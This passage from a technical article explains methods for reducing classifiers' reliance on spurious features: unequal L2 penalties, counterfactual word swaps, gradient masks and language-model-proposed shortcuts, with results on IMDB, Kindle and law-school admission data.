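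If the penalty applies only to spurious words, a longer list of core words cannot help, because the penalty treats core words the same as words that are neither core nor spurious. Accuracy on edited IMDB reviews was almost the same with the short list (63.2 per cent) and the full one (63.4 per cent). If the penalty instead applies to every word outside the core list, adding a core word to the list exempts it.

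### Unequal penalties as rescaling

Unequal penalties are equivalent to an ordinary L2 penalty on rescaled features. Suppose word j adds pⱼwⱼ² to the objective, and define vⱼ = √pⱼ × wⱼ. The penalty becomes vⱼ², and the word's contribution to the output becomes

wⱼxⱼ = vⱼ × (xⱼ/√pⱼ)

Dividing each feature by √pⱼ and applying an equal penalty therefore gives the same predictions as applying the unequal penalties. *yaglm* (2021), which describes a Python package for regression models, uses this substitution to solve ridge regression with unequal penalties. Making a word's penalty 100 times stronger has the same effect as changing its indicator from 1 to 0.1. Because the L2 penalty favours large features, penalizing the spurious words more makes it favour the core words.

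In the earlier two-word example, a penalty of λ = 0.01 on both words gave the common spurious word 5.6 times the weight of the rare core word. With λ = 1 for the spurious word and λ = 0.0001 for the core word, the spurious word's weight is 0.039 and the core word's is 2.82, so relative reliance falls to 0.014.

We can also extend the earlier formula for two features with correlation ρ, where the label equals the core feature. With separate penalties, relative reliance on the spurious feature is

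ρλ_c/(λ_s + 1 − ρ²)

Reliance on the spurious feature is proportional to λ_c, the penalty on the core feature. If λ_c is zero, reliance is zero for any value of λ_s. This fits an experiment in which Wang and colleagues started with all three penalties at zero and raised one at a time. Accuracy on edited IMDB reviews depended mainly on λ_c and fell as λ_c increased.

The penalty on the spurious feature matters more when the core feature is noisy. In the earlier example of this, a penalty of 1 on the spurious feature alone lowers relative reliance from 1.18 to 0.19, whereas penalizing both features equally lowered it only to 0.95. However, penalizing the spurious feature alone also raises the mean squared error on ordinary data from 0.11 to 0.16.

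Adding random noise to a feature during training acts like a penalty on its weight, so adding noise only to spurious features penalizes their weights more than those of other features. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) hypothesize that noise in non-causal features brings a relative improvement in out-of-domain accuracy, and that noise in causal features lowers accuracy both in and out of domain.

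### Gender in law school admissions

Wang and colleagues also applied their loss to about 65,000 admission records from US law schools. They treated admission test (LSAT) scores and grades as core features and gender as spurious. Their main measure was the equal-opportunity gap, which is the difference between the share of admitted men and the share of admitted women whom the classifier correctly predicts will be admitted.

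With an ordinary L2 penalty, the gap was 0.102. A separate, strong penalty on gender reduced it to 0.023, while accuracy fell only from 79.6 to 79.5 per cent. Penalizing all non-core features left the gap at 0.100, the reverse of the result for reviews. However, the tuned λ was 10 for gender alone and only 0.001 for all non-core features, which was probably too weak to have much effect.

Calling gender spurious here is partly a decision about what admissions should depend on. The correlation between gender and admission might well persist in new data from the same schools.

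### Swapping core words and flipping labels

Wang and Culotta changed the training data instead of the penalty. Their method, a form of counterfactual data augmentation, replaces the core words in each training text with antonyms, reverses the label and adds the result to the original data. For example, it turns a negative sentence about a free, boring book into a positive one about a free, interesting book, so "free" appears in both classes.

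One version of the method finds the core words automatically. For each word with a large weight, it searches for two texts that have opposite labels and are nearly identical apart from one such word in each, such as "Fantastic film" and "Terrible film". It found 32 words for the IMDB data, 27 of which annotators considered core, and 23 for Kindle, 19 of which were core. Wang and Culotta took antonyms from online dictionaries and kept only those whose weight in the original classifier had the opposite sign.

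The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Texts added to the training data | IMDB-L, original | IMDB-L, edited | Kindle, original | Kindle, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 61.5 | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| Swaps of automatically found words | 74.2 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 62.4 |
| Swaps of annotated words with large weights | 76.0 | 81.8 | 88.2 | 66.2 |
| Swaps of annotated words from the whole vocabulary | 77.3 | 85.7 | 75.2 | 72.0 |
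| Reviews edited by people | 81.8 | 86.9 | – | – |

On IMDB-L, swapping the 282 annotated words raised accuracy on edited reviews by 24 points, almost as much as adding 1,707 reviews that people had rewritten. Automatic swaps lowered accuracy on the original reviews by 4 to 7 points. This drop cannot come only from weaker reliance on spurious words that still help on those reviews, because the human edits did not lower accuracy there. Swapping words one at a time can also produce unnatural or wrongly labelled texts.

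The loss of accuracy on the original texts was larger on Kindle. Going from the shorter annotated list to the whole vocabulary lowered accuracy on the originals by 13 points and raised it on the edited texts by 5.8. The shorter list scored best on the earlier measure of correct responses to the edits (the sum of the two accuracies minus 100), with 54.4 points, compared with 47.2 for the whole vocabulary and 40.2 without swaps.

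Some of the benefit comes from having more training texts. When Wang and Culotta cut the augmented IMDB-L data back to its original size, accuracy on edited reviews was between 71.3 and 84.8 per cent, still far above 61.5. They describe the resulting changes as smaller than 4 points, but the changes in their figures are as large as 9.4 points.

Swapping the annotated words from the whole vocabulary also helped an LSTM, raising its accuracy on edited Kindle texts from 64.2 to 84.0 per cent but lowering its accuracy on the originals from 90.8 to 86.4 per cent.

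### Why "free" keeps some of its weight

Augmentation raised the weight of "free" from −1.41 to −0.919, "movie" from −0.236 to 0.028, and "good" from 0.231 to 0.714. As a result, the output for "Really good movie" rose from −0.005 to 0.742, which made the prediction correct.

"Free" may have kept 65 per cent of its weight because many sentences containing it had no counterpart. Wang and Culotta's method creates counterparts only for texts that contain a listed core word. Suppose that 20 per cent of the texts containing a word are positive. A classifier fitted to that word alone, without a penalty, gives it a weight of log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. If half of those texts gain a counterpart with the opposite label, the positive share rises to 40 per cent and the weight becomes −0.41, and if all of them do, the weight becomes zero.

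With a full set of counterparts, the covariance between "free" and the label is also zero, so even a strong L2 penalty no longer favours the word.

The same reasoning explains how augmentation can do harm. Suppose a review calls a film's plot dull and its acting wooden, and an editor changes only "dull" to "lively" and labels the result positive. "Wooden" now occurs with both labels, like "free". Joshi and He show in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) that the model treats unedited core features as spurious, and that editing only a small subset of core features can be worse than no augmentation. This may be one reason accuracy on original IMDB-L reviews was lowest with the shortest word list.

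Edits can also introduce new shortcuts. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the example of annotators who must rewrite texts without negation and all choose the same alternative wording, which a classifier can then use as a shortcut.

Language models can now write counterfactual texts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses them for the task of judging whether one sentence, the premise, supports or contradicts another, the hypothesis. The method finds two-word phrases strongly associated with a label, then has language models rewrite the premise so that the label changes while the hypothesis stays the same. The suspect phrase therefore occurs with conflicting labels. Treating such phrases as spurious is safer here than in sentiment classification, where a phrase strongly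 associated with a label may well be a core feature.

### When some core features are missing from the list

*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies what happens when a developer knows only some of the core features. In the paper's artificial data, the label is a number that depends on both known and unknown core features. A shortcut is correlated with these features in training but random in testing. The L2 penalty applies equally to the shortcut and the unknown core features, but not to the known ones.

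When the shortcut was almost uncorrelated with the unlisted core features, this penalty lowered the mean squared error on test data from 0.76 to 0.0001. When the correlation was 0.41, the penalty raised the error from 0.24 to 1.48, because it moved weight from the unlisted core features to the shortcut. A targeted penalty, 1,000 times stronger on the shortcut than on any other feature, kept the error at 0.0002 or below in both cases.

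The targeted penalty is meant to depend on each feature's estimated causal effect on the label. Hong and colleagues set these values by hand, so their results show how well a penalty works when the developer already knows which feature is the shortcut.

They also state that an L2 penalty never increases the size of the shortcut's weight. Their proof shows this only for the weights along certain combinations of features, not for each feature's own weight. With the earlier pair of correlated features, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 increased the spurious weight from 0 to 0.225, which contradicts the claim for individual weights.

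### Marking the irrelevant parts of an input

In a neural network, no single weight belongs to a word or a pixel. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, build on a method that penalizes the network's gradient instead, meaning how much the output changes when a part of the input changes slightly. For each training example, a mask m marks the irrelevant parts, and training minimizes

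loss + λ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x)‖² + weight decay

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. For a linear classifier, the gradient is simply the weight vector, so this is an extra L2 penalty on the weights of the marked words.

In a deep network, the gradient can be small at a training example but large nearby. Ghitu and colleagues therefore penalize the largest gradient they can find while varying the marked parts of the input. They tested this on film reviews by adding "spielberg" to the start of every positive training review and "jonah" to the start of every negative one. In each test review, they inserted one of the two names at random. Worst-group accuracy was 0.1 per cent with ordinary training, 64.7 per cent (standard deviation 20 points between runs) with the basic gradient penalty and 83.0 per cent (standard deviation 12 points) with the best of their methods.

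Masks on 20 per cent of the training examples could be enough, and the quality of the masks mattered more than their number. In image tests, masks that were too large did the most damage because they also suppressed core features.

These experiments are weak evidence that weight decay alone can replace annotations. On digit images with a decoy patch, much as on DecoyDERM, the accuracy of four methods depended on weight decay but not on the share of examples with masks. A fifth method, which bounds the gradient most strictly, failed at every strength of weight decay when no example had a mask. Without masks, every method reduces to ordinary training with weight decay, so these two results are hard to reconcile unless other training settings differed.

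### Deciding what counts as spurious

Annotating words takes much less work than rewriting reviews. In their earlier paper, Wang and Culotta labelled a few hundred words and trained a second classifier to tell spurious words from core ones. Its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.82 when they trained and tested it on words from the same dataset, and 0.70 to 0.74 when they trained it on a different dataset.

They then removed the words most likely to be spurious from sentiment classifiers. On sentences where such a word points to the wrong class, AUROC rose by up to 0.2 for IMDB and 0.3 for Kindle. It fell by about 0.2 on sentences where the word points to the right class. These sentences were more common, so overall performance gradually declined. Whether removal improves overall performance therefore depends on how often the association fails in use.

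Annotators in these studies agreed on whether a word was core for 96 per cent of words, and most disagreements in the earlier study concerned slang and abbreviations. The labels differ more between papers. Annotators found 282 core words in the IMDB vocabulary for one of Wang's papers and 362 for another. "Definitely" is an example of a spurious word in one paper and a core word in another. The role of some words also depends on context, such as "joke" in "tells funny jokes" and "this movie is a joke".

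Shortcuts that nobody has listed are harder to deal with. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026), a paper on automatic grading of second-language speech, points out that a shortcut can be removed, reweighted or penalized only if it is an explicit input to the model. The length of an answer, for example, can influence a grade without being a separate input.

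*UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to propose candidate spurious features. The model reads training texts without their labels and looks for patterns that recur but should not matter for the task. It writes each one as a rule that a program can check, so the candidates can include structural patterns as well as single words.

A language model can also supply the penalty for each feature, as in LLM-Lasso, a 2025 method described in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026). Cross-validation determines how strongly these penalties influence the classifier, and the choice can vary enough to make the classifier depend on them too much. Cross-validation on ordinary data also does not favor classifiers that ignore spurious features.

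Other methods rely on an assumption about which features are spurious instead of a list. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) penalizes some dimensions of a network's internal representation more than others, assuming that shortcuts are more strongly correlated with the label than core features are. That may be true for coloured digits, but in the Kindle reviews such a rule could penalize "boring" more than "free".

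Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, use the pretrained language model itself as the source of information. One of their methods adds an L2 penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights θ₀:

Σ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

An ordinary L2 penalty pulls the weights towards zero, whereas this one pulls them towards their pretrained values, which the task's labels have not affected. Chew and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Amazon reviews in which "movie" occurred only in negative texts. With ordinary fine-tuning, the words closest to "movie" in the model's internal representation changed from neutral ones such as "film" to negative ones such as "disappointing". Their measure of this change was 67.4 with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.8 with the penalty. The method assumes that the pretrained model has not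 already learned the spurious association. But the model's pretraining text probably includes many film reviews, so the model may already link Spielberg's name with praise.
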